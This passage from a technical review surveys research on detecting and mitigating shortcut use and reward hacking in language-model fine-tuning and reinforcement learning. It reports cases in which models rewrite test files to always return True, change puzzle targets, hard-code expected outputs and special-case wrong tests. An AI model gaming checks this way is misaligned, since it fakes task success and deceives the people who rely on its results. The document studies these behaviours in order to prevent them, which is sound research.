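5. Inspect the 16 responses closest to each centre. The cluster with more genuine solutions counts as the genuine one.

In the experiments, a strong language model took the role of the human inspector. It did not know which shortcut to look for.

The score depends on the squared distances d⁺ to the genuine centre and d⁻ to the shortcut centre:

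score = exp(−d⁻) / (exp(−d⁺) + exp(−d⁻))

A response with d⁺ = 0.8 and d⁻ = 0.3 scores 0.62. Any response closer to the shortcut centre scores above 0.5.

Because the score is relative, the method needs enough samples of both kinds. In mathematics after 10 training steps, F1 also fell with more clusters, from 0.75 with two to 0.72 with three and 0.63 with four.

### What the fingerprints detect

Wang, Pham and colleagues compared the fingerprints with simpler representations on mathematics problems with leaked answers. They clustered the same responses by a text embedding, which summarises the wording as a list of numbers, and by the model's internal activations in the selected layers. The last two columns show how many responses in each fingerprint cluster passed the counterfactual test.

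| Training step | F1, fingerprints | F1, activations | F1, text embedding | Genuine in the better cluster | Genuine in the worse cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 80% | 36% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 82% | 34% |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 75% | 23% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 47% | 4.5% |

In the early steps, when a filter matters most, the fingerprints also did much better than TRACE (at most 0.53) and a 72-billion-parameter judge that read the traces (at most 0.43). But a third of the solutions in the worse cluster at step 10 are genuine, and a filter that discarded the whole cluster would lose them.

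By step 20, 92% of the responses used the leak and F1 fell to 0.16. Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute the drop to k-means, which tends to produce clusters of similar size, but a value this low is still puzzling. If shortcuts are the positive class, flagging a random half of the responses would give an F1 of 0.65. Either nearly all the shortcuts ended up in the wrong cluster, or the F1 was computed with genuine responses as the positive class.

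On AR-LSAT's multiple-choice logic questions, the fingerprints had an F1 of about 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE and 0.4 for the judge. On programming problems, the values were about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, respectively. The comparison slightly favours the fingerprints because they had 32 inspected examples and the other methods had none.

The high F1 on AR-LSAT may also be largely due to how common shortcuts were. In the group of traces that Wang, Pham and colleagues used to compare text lengths at step 5, 226 of 258 were shortcuts. Flagging every trace in such a group would give an F1 of 0.93, higher than the 0.83 they report for the fingerprints at the same step. In the corresponding mathematics group, only 109 of 370 traces were shortcuts, so flagging every trace would give 0.46, and the 0.77 in the table is a real improvement. For programming, the clusters are more informative than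 F1, since only 9% or 10% of the traces in the worse cluster passed the counterfactual test, compared with more than half in the better one.

It is less clear what the clusters represent. The genuine solutions may mostly belong to easier problems, because the model can solve those without the leak. The fingerprints might then partly separate easy problems from hard ones. Wang, Pham and colleagues found no consistent difference in length between the two groups, but they did not compare difficulty.

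Two groups may also be too few. On AR-LSAT, a plot of the fingerprints showed roughly two clusters at step 10. A third cluster had appeared by step 25, when F1 had fallen from 0.83 to 0.77.

### Training on the solutions that remain

Wang, Pham and colleagues then used the fingerprints to select solutions for rejection fine-tuning, pausing reinforcement learning after 10 steps in mathematics and 20 in programming. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for these two tasks and Qwen3-4B for AR-LSAT. True accuracy counts only answers that pass the counterfactual test.

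| Training | Mathematics, true accuracy | Mathematics, with the leak | Programming, true accuracy | Programming, with the leak | AR-LSAT, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompts throughout | 48.4% | – | 36.5% | – | – |
| Leaked prompts, no intervention | 5.7% | 67.9% | 16.2% | 81.9% | 44.3% |
| Starting point for SFT | 30.5% | 42.0% | 19.6% | 49.5% | 45.6% |
| SFT on random correct solutions | 32.0% | 45.8% | 15.9% | 54.6% | 48.3% |
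| SFT after filtering with TRACE | 35.0% | 47.1% | 15.4% | 67.2% | 50.4% |
| SFT after filtering with fingerprints | 37.1% | 45.7% | 23.3% | 32.8% | 53.5% |

(AR-LSAT has no leak to remove, so it has no clean version and no separate true accuracy.)

In mathematics, filtering with fingerprints ended 31.4 points above no intervention, but 24.8 of those points came from stopping early, at step 10. SFT on random correct solutions added 1.5 points, and choosing the solutions by fingerprint added another 5.1. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut would also need some way to tell when to stop.

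The lead over TRACE is 2.1 points, or about nine of the 440 test problems, while sampling error alone is about 2.3 points for each result. The difference is clearer in the training data, where 88% of the solutions kept by the fingerprints passed the counterfactual test, compared with 71% for TRACE. The accuracies at the starting point suggest that about 73% of correct solutions (30.5 / 42.0) would have passed without any filter. If the training problems resemble the test problems, TRACE's selection was no cleaner than a random one.

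When the mathematics prompt contained the leaked answer, filtering left the model's accuracy about the same as random selection did (45.7% and 45.8%). That figure includes problems the model can also solve without the leak, so the gap between accuracy with and without the leak is a better measure of dependence. The gap was 11.5 points at the start and rose to 13.8 after random selection. After filtering with fingerprints it fell to 8.6, so the model depended on the leak somewhat less but still used it.

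The evidence from programming is stronger. There, SFT on random correct solutions or on TRACE's selection lowered true accuracy below its starting point and made the model more dependent on the leak. Filtering with fingerprints raised true accuracy by 3.7 points and cut the gap from 29.9 points to 9.5. The model still fell far short of the 36.5% it reached with clean prompts.

On AR-LSAT, the gain over random selection was 5.2 points, or 12 of 230 questions. The filter was meant to remove guesses from the training data, but lucky guesses count as correct in the evaluation, so the improvement is weak evidence that the model reasons better.

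## Dropping, down-weighting or reordering flagged samples

Wang, Pham and colleagues discarded the solutions that their fingerprints flagged, while Cao and colleagues kept suspicious samples at a lower weight. A developer with the same scores could do either, or keep the weights unchanged and move the flagged samples to a different point in training.

### What each action does to the loss

Fine-tuning lowers a weighted average of the sample losses:

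L = Σᵢ wᵢ lossᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Each sample's weight w is normally 1. Dropping a flagged sample sets its weight to 0, and down-weighting sets it between 0 and 1. Suppose 900 of 1,000 mathematics problems leak their answers. Reducing their weight from 1 to 0.1 lowers their share of the total weight in the average from 90% to 47% (90 / 190). Multiplying the weight of the other 100 problems by 10 gives the same share (900 / 1,900), so raising the weight of unflagged samples is another way to down-weight the flagged ones.

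Dropping the 900 flagged problems also removes whatever else they teach. If all the geometry problems leak, the model gets no geometry training. Down-weighting them preserves some of that training, but the model is still partly exposed to the leak.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, compared dropping samples with weighting them in fine-tuned image and text classifiers. They balanced class sizes rather than acting on a shortcut flag, so their results apply here only by analogy. When they gave the smaller class more weight on celebrity photographs and online comments, accuracy on the worst-performing group fell during training until it was no better than without balancing. They believe the model overfitted the few samples with large weights, and found that well-timed early stopping reduced the problem.

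Dropping samples from the larger class avoided this collapse but hurt performance on a set of bird photographs. Most land birds in the set appear on land and most water birds on water, so the background is a shortcut. Land birds outnumber water birds 3.31 to 1. Dropping land birds at random until the classes were equal also removed about 70% of the few land birds on water, which were counterexamples to the shortcut. Combining the two approaches, by dropping part of the larger class and sampling the smaller one more often, worked best on both the birds and the comments.

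### Thresholds and budgets

With a threshold, the number of samples removed depends on the data. A fixed budget keeps a set number, such as the best 3,000 of 10,000 samples, whatever their scores. Even with a perfect indicator, this budget discards at least 6,000 good samples if 1,000 of the 10,000 use a shortcut, and it keeps at least 2,000 samples that use a shortcut if 9,000 do.

A threshold adapts to both cases, but only if a given score keeps the same meaning as the model changes. Gradual weights, such as those of ShortcutScore and DynaCF, avoid treating samples just above and just below a cutoff very differently.

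### Just Train Twice

Two older methods for classifiers derive the weights from a model's own mistakes, so nobody has to label the shortcut in the training data. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train an ordinary classifier for a limited time and collect the training samples it gets wrong. They then train a second model in which each error counts λ times:

loss = λ × (sum over the errors) + (sum over all other samples)

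If the first model relies on the background, it will classify a water bird on land as a land bird. Its errors should therefore contain many counterexamples to the shortcut. The table compares the method with ordinary training and with group DRO, which uses group labels for all the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, Just Train Twice | Worst group, group DRO | All samples, ordinary | All samples, Just Train Twice |
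|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| Celebrity photographs | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| Online comments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

The first model's errors were a very imprecise indicator of which samples belonged to the worst group. Only 2.2% of the errors on MultiNLI and 19.1% of those on the bird photographs came from that group. About half of the bird errors were water birds on water, which fit the shortcut. The model probably misclassified them because water birds make up only 23% of the training data.

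Removing these apparent false alarms from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every error with a random sample from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%, so the mix of groups mattered far more than the particular photographs. Upweighting can work with an imprecise indicator because wrongly flagged samples only count more often, whereas a filter with the same precision would discard mostly good data.

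The method still requires someone to know the shortcut. Liu and colleagues chose λ and the length of the first training run by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5% on the bird dataset and 40.6% on the celebrity dataset, both below the table's figures for ordinary training. The labelled validation set can be small, though, and 119 photographs were enough for the bird dataset.

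They also tried recalculating the errors while the second model was training. On the birds, worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they did this every 50 epochs (passes through the data) but 77.1% when they did it every 10. This is probably because the second model stops misclassifying the counterexamples once they have extra weight, so they lose that weight and the shortcut can return. DynaCF, by contrast, gained from frequent updates, so developers can't assume that either schedule will work.

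### Learning from Failure

A year earlier, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trained two networks side by side and made one of them biased on purpose. They had observed that a shortcut is harmful only when it is easier to learn than the task. In one dataset of handwritten digits, 99% of the digits had the colour assigned to their value. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% once colour and digit no longer matched, compared with 96.4% when trained on uncorrelated data. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, although the digit predicted the colour just as well. Networks also learned the samples that fit a harmful shortcut first.

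The biased network therefore trains with a loss that favours what it already finds easy:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability of the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient is the usual one multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, a sample at p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual gradient and a sample at p = 0.1 keeps only 20%, so the network concentrates on the shortcut. The second network trains with the ordinary loss, but each sample has the weight

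w = loss of biased network / (loss of biased network + loss of second network)

If the biased network's loss is 0.05 and the other network's is 0.5, the sample is easy for the biased network and its weight is 0.09. If the losses are 3.0 and 0.5, the weight is 0.86.

| Digits that fit the colour shortcut | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% |
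| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% |

The method depends on deliberately biasing the first network. When Nam and colleagues trained that network with the ordinary loss instead, it partly learned the digits and no longer singled out the counterexamples, so the second network reached only 49.9% accuracy in the 99% case.

### When reweighting has nothing to work with

The table shows that accuracy falls as counterexamples become rarer. Reweighting can't help when there are none, because a model that copies and a model that reasons can both reach zero loss on every sample, and the weighted average is then zero for both whatever the weights. *Learning from Failure* assumes that counterexamples exist, and *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (2023) states that its reweighting method does not apply when all the data fit the shortcut.

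When every prompt leaks its answer, dropping the flagged prompts removes all the training data. Filtering solutions instead can keep those that solve the problem without relying on the leak.

Wrong labels cause a different failure. Networks learn them late, as they do counterexamples, so both appear among the first model's errors. Suppose 1,000 samples include 20 counterexamples and 50 wrong labels, and the first model gets these 70 wrong. With λ = 20, the wrong labels receive 43% of the total weight in the second run and the counterexamples 17%. Hard samples can have a similar effect. On data without a shortcut, the method in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* tended to misclassify them as counterexamples, and accuracy fell slightly.

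The first model may also make no errors to use. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that Just Train Twice can fail if the first model overfits the training data. Large language models can memorise a small fine-tuning set quickly, so this risk applies to them too. Errors are also harder to define for written solutions, which are not simply right or wrong like a class label. A developer would have to count a solution as an error when its loss is high, but unusual wording can also raise the loss.

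### Does the order of training matter?

Reordering doesn't change any sample's weight, so it can work only if what the model learns early limits what it learns later. This is plausible in SFT, because the push towards a correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If genuine solutions have raised the probability of an answer from 0.1 to 0.9, a leaked problem with the same answer pushes with strength 0.1 instead of 0.9. This is an argument for putting flagged samples last.

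The argument against reordering is that the last samples can overwrite what the model learned earlier. This happened to Park and colleagues' image classifiers, which learned to follow texture after a single pass through fully correlated data.

Little research has sorted fine-tuning data by a shortcut indicator. The closest study of supervised fine-tuning put the shortcut samples first. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Debiasing*, noticed that LoRA and similar techniques learn shortcut samples quickly but are slow to learn the others. They trained a very small model to exploit the shortcuts and used its probability p for the correct label as the indicator. In each epoch t of T, they drew a new training set with

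sampling probability ∝ p^S, where S = β − 2t/T

If β is 1, S falls from about 1 to −1. At first, a sample with p = 0.9 is three times as likely to enter the training set as one with p = 0.3, but by the end it is a third as likely.

With LoRA on Llama-3.2-1B, this raised accuracy on test sets designed so that the shortcuts fail from 61.3% to 65.1% in natural language inference, from 65.2% to 67.3% in fact checking, and from 44.6% to 49.9% in paraphrase detection. Accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changed.

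However, the sampling rule also changes how often the model sees each sample, so in effect it weights samples differently over time. In an ablation with BERT, Lee and colleagues started with the shortcut samples and added the others in stages without resampling. Accuracy on the inference test was 50.7%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary training and 64.1% for the full method. This variant repeats the shortcut samples more often, so it doesn't isolate the effect of order either.

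Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did isolate the effect of order in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, but they sorted by difficulty. They fine-tuned three base models on the same 20,000 mathematics problems in different orders, using five families of difficulty measures. Some measures are based on the problem, such as its number of reasoning steps, and others on the model's uncertainty or confidence. Each test had 512 problems. The table shows accuracy when they sorted by the number of reasoning steps.

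| Model and test | Shuffled | Fewest steps first | Most steps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K | 62.5% | 60.4% | 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 60.4% | 59.8% | 65.6% |
| Gemma3-4B, GSM8K | 53.5% | 54.3% | 56.1% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 18.6% | 21.9% | 20.3% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 18.8% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Gemma3-4B, MATH | 21.7% | 25.8% | 19.5% |

Starting with long problems helped all three models on GSM8K, but on the harder MATH test the best order depended on the model. About four in ten of the accuracies that Jia and colleagues report were below the shuffled baseline, although they write that sorting by problem difficulty consistently beat shuffling. Sampling error alone is about two percentage points for each accuracy, so many of the small differences may be due to chance.

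Difficulty is also a poor indicator of shortcuts. A problem with a leaked answer looks easy if difficulty is measured by the model's success rate, but hard if it is measured by the number of steps. The tests measured accuracy rather than how much the model depended on a cue.

Evidence on whether an early advantage lasts comes from pretraining. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 10 billion tokens in order of difficulty. With most difficulty measures, the sorted data gave better results for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, and then the lead narrowed. Sorting only the data for an initial phase and shuffling the rest gave lasting gains of up to 3.5%.

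### Predicting when reward hacking will take over

In reinforcement learning, the most direct evidence on the order of training samples comes from *SimHack*, which carried out 325 GRPO runs on programming problems with two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. In the main environment, the prompt names a function, run_tests(), that will evaluate the program, but does not include its code. The model can get full reward for a wrong solution by writing its own run_tests() that accepts it.

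The researchers define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. To predict it without running the training, they simulate what happens to each prompt:

1. Estimate from the untrained model what share of rollouts is correct, hacking or other.
2. Draw simulated rollouts from these shares for the prompts that the curriculum schedules next.
3. Update the shares of all prompts, including those not in the batch.
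4. Repeat until the end of training, and run the whole simulation 100 times to get a range of onsets.

In simplified form, the update is

new shares ∝ α × old shares + β

where α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies and β adds new ones. Both depend on the simulated rollouts, so successful hacking on one prompt can make hacking more likely on another. The researchers fit this relationship to a few real runs.

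They fitted the simulator to 10 runs of the smaller model, then predicted the onset for the larger one under eight new training set-ups, each with 10 real runs for comparison. The median prediction was off by 11.3% on average. Using five of the real runs to predict the other five gave an average error of 23.5%. Both errors were zero in one set-up, probably because hacking never became dominant there. Excluding that set-up, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

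The researchers then used the simulator to choose four hand-designed curricula and tested them against four simpler ones: random order, easy problems first, and two that sorted prompts by a shortcut indicator, putting those with the most initial hacking either first or last. In real training, the chosen curricula reached the onset of hacking 96.6% later on average than the simpler ones. Before the onset, their rate of correct solutions without hacking was 4.7% higher in relative terms. This is strong evidence that order affects when hacking takes over, but it does not show that reordering can prevent hacking altogether.

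Starting with easy problems led to an earlier onset of hacking than many of the alternatives. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct rollouts compete with the hacks. The initial hacking rate was a poor predictor of onset, since a model that hacked more before training sometimes took longer to reach it. A filter that scores prompts only before training could miss those that lead to hacking later.

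The simulator can also help find them. The researchers used it to rank prompts by β, which measures how much hacking on one prompt spreads to others. The highest-ranked prompt asks for the number of ways to colour a grid. In the example rollout, the program returned fixed answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others. Such hard-coding was rare at first but eventually dominated training. The ranking could help choose which prompts to inspect or drop, but the reported delay comes from reordering prompts, not from removing them.

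The simulator requires a reliable detector of hacking, earlier runs on the same pool of prompts, and a large sample from the untrained model. In the main environment, the researchers drew 1,024 rollouts for each of 992 prompts, about as many rollouts as 20 training runs of the larger model generate.

### Choosing an action

The choice depends mainly on how far the developer trusts the indicator, how many samples it flags and whether the model can learn something from the flagged samples that it can't learn from the others. The mixed results of Shuieh and colleagues showed that a large flagged share doesn't prove damage. Reordering makes most sense when the indicator is doubtful, because it discards nothing, but the developer should check the result with a counterfactual test. The recommendations below are a judgement based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested them as a set.

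| Confidence in the indicator | Share of samples flagged | Do they carry unique content? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Small | No | Drop them |
| High | Small | Yes | Down-weight them |
| High | Large | No | Drop enough to weaken the shortcut, and keep all counterexamples |
| High | Large | Yes | Down-weight them and stop training early |
| High | Nearly all | Either | Remove the cue or add counterexamples, since none of the three actions is enough |
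| Low | Small | Either | Keep them, or down-weight them slightly |
| Low | Large | Either | Keep them, test the indicator on labelled cases, and try a different order |

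## Screening solutions before supervised fine-tuning

A stronger model, called the teacher, often writes the solutions for SFT. Developers usually filter these by outcome, keeping a solution if its final answer matches the key or its program passes the tests. This removes many mistakes with little effort, but shortcuts exploit the same proxy, so solutions that pass by a shortcut stay in the training set.

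Wang, Pham and colleagues used gradient fingerprints to filter out mathematics and programming solutions that exploited a leak they had planted themselves. Shortcuts can also enter the data without anyone planting them, because teacher models sometimes cheat on their own.

### Hacks that pass the outcome filter

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic puzzle. The model has to combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. In one puzzle, the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10, the target is 57, and a solution is 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10.

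The model receives two short Python files. The first contains the numbers, the target and an empty space for the expression, and the second contains the function that checks the expression. The model has to return both files, so it can change either of them. This allows two separate rewards:

proxy reward = 1 if the returned test accepts the returned solution, otherwise 0

true reward = 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle, otherwise 0

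A solution with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is a hack. Khalifa and colleagues can calculate the true reward exactly and with almost no compute, which is rarely possible outside puzzles.

The researchers had o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, write about 16,000 solutions. When o4-mini found no answer, it occasionally rewrote the test so that the test always returned True. The researchers applied the usual filter, keeping the 15,599 solutions with a proxy reward of 1. About 187 of these (1.2%) were hacks.

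Roughly 590 of o4-mini's 16,000 attempts did not solve the puzzle. The filter removed the 400 or so that failed openly and kept the 187 in which the model had tampered with a file, so the remaining data contain no examples of a model failing honestly.

### From 1.2% of the data to most of the rollouts

Khalifa and colleagues first ran reinforcement learning without SFT on eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models never received the true reward. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle.

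The researchers then fine-tuned those six models on the 15,599 solutions for five epochs and repeated the reinforcement learning. Hacking was close to zero after fine-tuning but began to rise within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, it peaked at 80% to 90% of rollouts during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. The true reward of both models fell as hacking increased, which means that hacks replaced honest solutions the models had been able to find.

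Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain why these models were resistant, but they did not test this.

A check right after SFT could easily miss the problem. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, repeated the SFT stage on Qwen3-8B with the same data and measured a hacking rate of 4.7%. That is about four times the rate in the training data, perhaps because the smaller model fails more puzzles than o4-mini and so has more chances to tamper.

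Even a low rate of hacking matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the rollouts. Khalifa and colleagues used groups of eight rollouts. If 4.7% of rollouts are hacks and they occur independently, about a third of the groups contain at least one. On a puzzle that the model can't solve, that hack may be the only rollout that earns any reward, which gives it the largest possible advantage. If one rollout in 10,000 were a hack, fewer than one group in 1,000 would contain any hacks.

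SFT may also influence how a model hacks. After SFT and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tampered with the test in nearly all of its hacks. On the puzzle above, it wrote that it had found no valid solution, left the expression empty and replaced the test with one that always returns True. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack without SFT, instead changed the target from 57 to 175 to match 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that models learn a particular way of hacking from the SFT data. But these are two different models, so part of the difference may not come from SFT.

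The hacking also carried over to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and showed them up to three of the tests for each problem. A language model then judged the programs that passed these visible tests. It labeled 3% of the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing programs as hacks, compared with 38% after SFT and reinforcement learning on the puzzles. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 3% after SFT and 17% after reinforcement learning. Most of the hacks were of a new kind, in which the program returned the expected answers to the visible tests without computing anything. The judge's agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial, so these rates are approximate.

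### How much contamination is too much?

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the share of hacks matters by building training sets of 2,000 solutions and replacing 5%, 10% or 20% of them with hacks. They used three models with about 3 billion parameters.

| Model | Hacking rate with 5% hacks | Hacking rate with 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45% to 52% |
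| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45% to 52% |

These are the rates at which hacking levelled off during reinforcement learning. Hacking also started earlier with more contamination, including in Llama-3.2-3B, where the final rates were the same.

Llama-3.2-3B was also used in the first experiment, where it trained on about 187 hacks among 15,599 solutions and hacked in fewer than 20% of rollouts. In this experiment, it trained on 100 hacks among 2,000 solutions and hacked in about 80%. It hacked far more despite seeing fewer distinct hacks, which suggests that honest solutions in the training data offset some of the damage. Khalifa and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on deliberate data poisoning, in which a nearly constant number of bad samples was enough to poison a model regardless of dataset size.

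The experiment has no training set of 2,000 with zero hacks, which matters for Qwen2.5-3B. The instruction-tuned version of that model reached a hacking rate of about 60% with no SFT, so SFT on data with 5% hacks may have lowered that rate. Also, the filtered data contained only about 187 hacks, while the 20% set needed 400, so that set must include repeated or additional ones. Repeats would make it less varied than its size suggests.

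These results do not establish a safe threshold. The lowest share anyone has tested, 1.2%, was enough to affect two models but had almost no effect on a third of similar size.

### Removing the hacks first

Khalifa and colleagues then removed every hack from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's filtered data before SFT and ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward rose to about 0.78, the highest of any remedy they tried. Because the two training sets differed by only about 1.2% of their solutions, this result is the best evidence that the hacks caused the later collapse, although it comes from one model.

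The filter also had an exact check of the true task, which evaluated each expression against the original numbers and target, so it missed no hacks and discarded no honest solutions. Khalifa and colleagues point out that developers need to run such a check only once, on a fixed set of solutions, whereas optimising the true reward directly would require running it on every rollout. For this puzzle, comparing the returned files with the originals would also have exposed the tampering. Neither method would detect a copied answer in a mathematics solution or a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question.

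A detector that catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest solutions, as in the earlier example, would remove 150 hacks and about 1,540 honest solutions. The remaining 13,900 or so solutions would include 37 hacks, or 0.27%. It is unknown whether that is low enough to prevent hacking in later reinforcement learning.

Ward and colleagues compared a perfect filter with a very weak one on more realistic data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on leading models' attempts at multi-turn programming tasks. A language model had judged half of the attempts to be hacks. The perfect filter removed all of the hacks. The weak filter removed a random 20% of the hacks, so about 44% of the remaining attempts were still hacks.

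On 99 new tasks with an ordinary prompt, the model trained after perfect filtering hacked less than about 5% of the time, and the models trained after weak or no filtering hacked more often. Ward and colleagues also tested the models with a prompt that explicitly told them to get around the intended solution. The model trained after perfect filtering then hacked on about 30% of tasks, roughly the same as before SFT. Perfect filtering had kept SFT from making the model more likely to hack but had not removed its existing tendency to do so.

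Their own method, GRAFT, uses the flagged samples. It adds two sets of neurons to the model. Flagged samples update only one set, which the researchers delete after training, while the other samples update both. GRAFT had labels for only 20% of the hacks, yet the model never hacked in the test with the explicit prompt, and it solved about as many tasks honestly as the model trained after perfect filtering. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that users may not want a model that ignores such an instruction. They trained only one model per method, and with only 99 tasks the uncertainty is large.

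### When all visible hacks are gone

Removing every hack may not be enough if the remaining solutions still contain reasoning about hacks. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a LessWrong post by Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), describes an experiment in which SFT on honest programs alone made a model hack more. The experiment used programming problems whose prompts show several tests, one of which is wrong. A correct program fails that test, and a program can pass it only by treating the test's input as a special case.

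1. They had GPT-4o-mini solve the problems with a system prompt (a general instruction placed before the problem) that urged it to pass the tests even if this required special cases. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones and removed any remaining hacks. This left 146 solutions. A language model did most of the checking, and the researchers found two or three more hacks by hand.
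3. They deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the problems and the honest solutions.

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original model on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the system prompt in the training data, hacking fell, as one would expect from training on honest programs, so deleting the prompt caused the increase.

This may be because SFT trains on the whole reasoning trace, including any plans to special-case tests, even when the final program is correct. In one problem, the task is to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test wrongly expects 20 for the input 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the mistake and considered adding a condition to pass the test, but decided to implement the correct logic first and returned the right program. A filter that checks the program keeps this solution. The model mentioned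 the tests in half of the 146 traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32% and identified a test as wrong in 20%. These remarks were a response to an instruction in the system prompt, so training on them without that prompt teaches the model to make them unprompted.

Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that shows no sign of it. This is thought to require that the model that wrote the text and the model trained on it share the same origin, so Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked frequently before training. All three models ended up hacking more than they did after training with the system prompt left in. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it may add to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

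One reader of the post suspected that the filter had mainly removed problems that invite hacking, so that the remaining traces discussed hacks on problems where hacking made little sense. Azarbal and colleagues replied that with ten attempts they could often find an honest solution even to problems that the model frequently hacked. Another reader asked for a training run on the programs without the traces, to test directly whether the reasoning causes the effect. The researchers agreed that this would be valuable, but the post does not include it.

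A third objection is that the system prompt was removed from the honest solutions but kept with the hacks, so the model trained on hacks could learn to hack only when told to. The claim that the honest solutions produced nearly as much hacking as the hacks alone rests on this unequal comparison. In a fairer comparison, with the prompt removed from both training sets, training on hacks produced more hacking.

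The evidence is limited to 146 solutions to one kind of programming problem, plus a multiple-choice version of the same problems. Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. There seems to be no independent replication, but members of the same team later used the effect in reverse. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025), they generate responses with prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then train models on those responses paired with prompts that permit it. They report that this prevented models from learning to write special cases for wrong tests and to overwrite evaluation functions.

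### Why filtering worked in one case and not the other

| | *Countdown-Code* | *Perfect Labels* |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the solutions | o4-mini, a stronger model | GPT-4o-mini, the model trained afterwards |
| Prompt | The same for writing and training | Urged hacking, then removed for training |
| Share of hacks before removal | 1.2% | 28% |
| Solutions after removal | About 15,400 | 146 |
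| Do honest solutions pass the visible tests? | Yes | No, because one test is wrong |
| When the researchers measured hacking | During and after reinforcement learning | Directly after SFT |

The change of prompt is probably the most important difference, because keeping the system prompt was enough to reverse Azarbal and colleagues' result. In *Countdown-Code*, nothing encouraged o4-mini to tamper, so its honest solutions probably contain little reasoning about tampering, though Khalifa and colleagues did not measure this.

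*Countdown-Code* shows that removing hacks can prevent reinforcement learning from amplifying them. Azarbal and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning after SFT, so their experiment does not show whether the extra hacking would have grown or disappeared.

An ordinary outcome filter, which keeps only programs that pass every test, would have done the most damage in the second experiment. Honest programs fail the incorrect test, so the filter would have kept only hacks. Developers who filter by tests should therefore first check that a correct program can pass them.

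For reasoning data, it also makes sense to record the prompt that produced each solution and train with that prompt. If the prompt encouraged a shortcut and has to be removed, checking only the final program isn't enough. Developers could also drop or rewrite traces that consider the shortcut, but Azarbal and colleagues did not report testing this.

### Ranking solutions can introduce a new bias

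After outcome filtering, developers often have more correct solutions than they need, so they rank them by a quality score. A common score is the average log probability that the model to be trained assigns to a solution's tokens. The assumption is that the model learns more easily from solutions to which it already assigns high probability.

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, found that ranking solutions by average log probability favours those with long steps. They collected 20 solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems, five from each of four teacher models, nearly all with correct answers. They then kept the five highest-ranked solutions per problem. The selected solutions had longer steps than the rest, and three related scores gave the same result. The analysis treated each sentence as a step, but other ways of splitting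 the text gave the same pattern.

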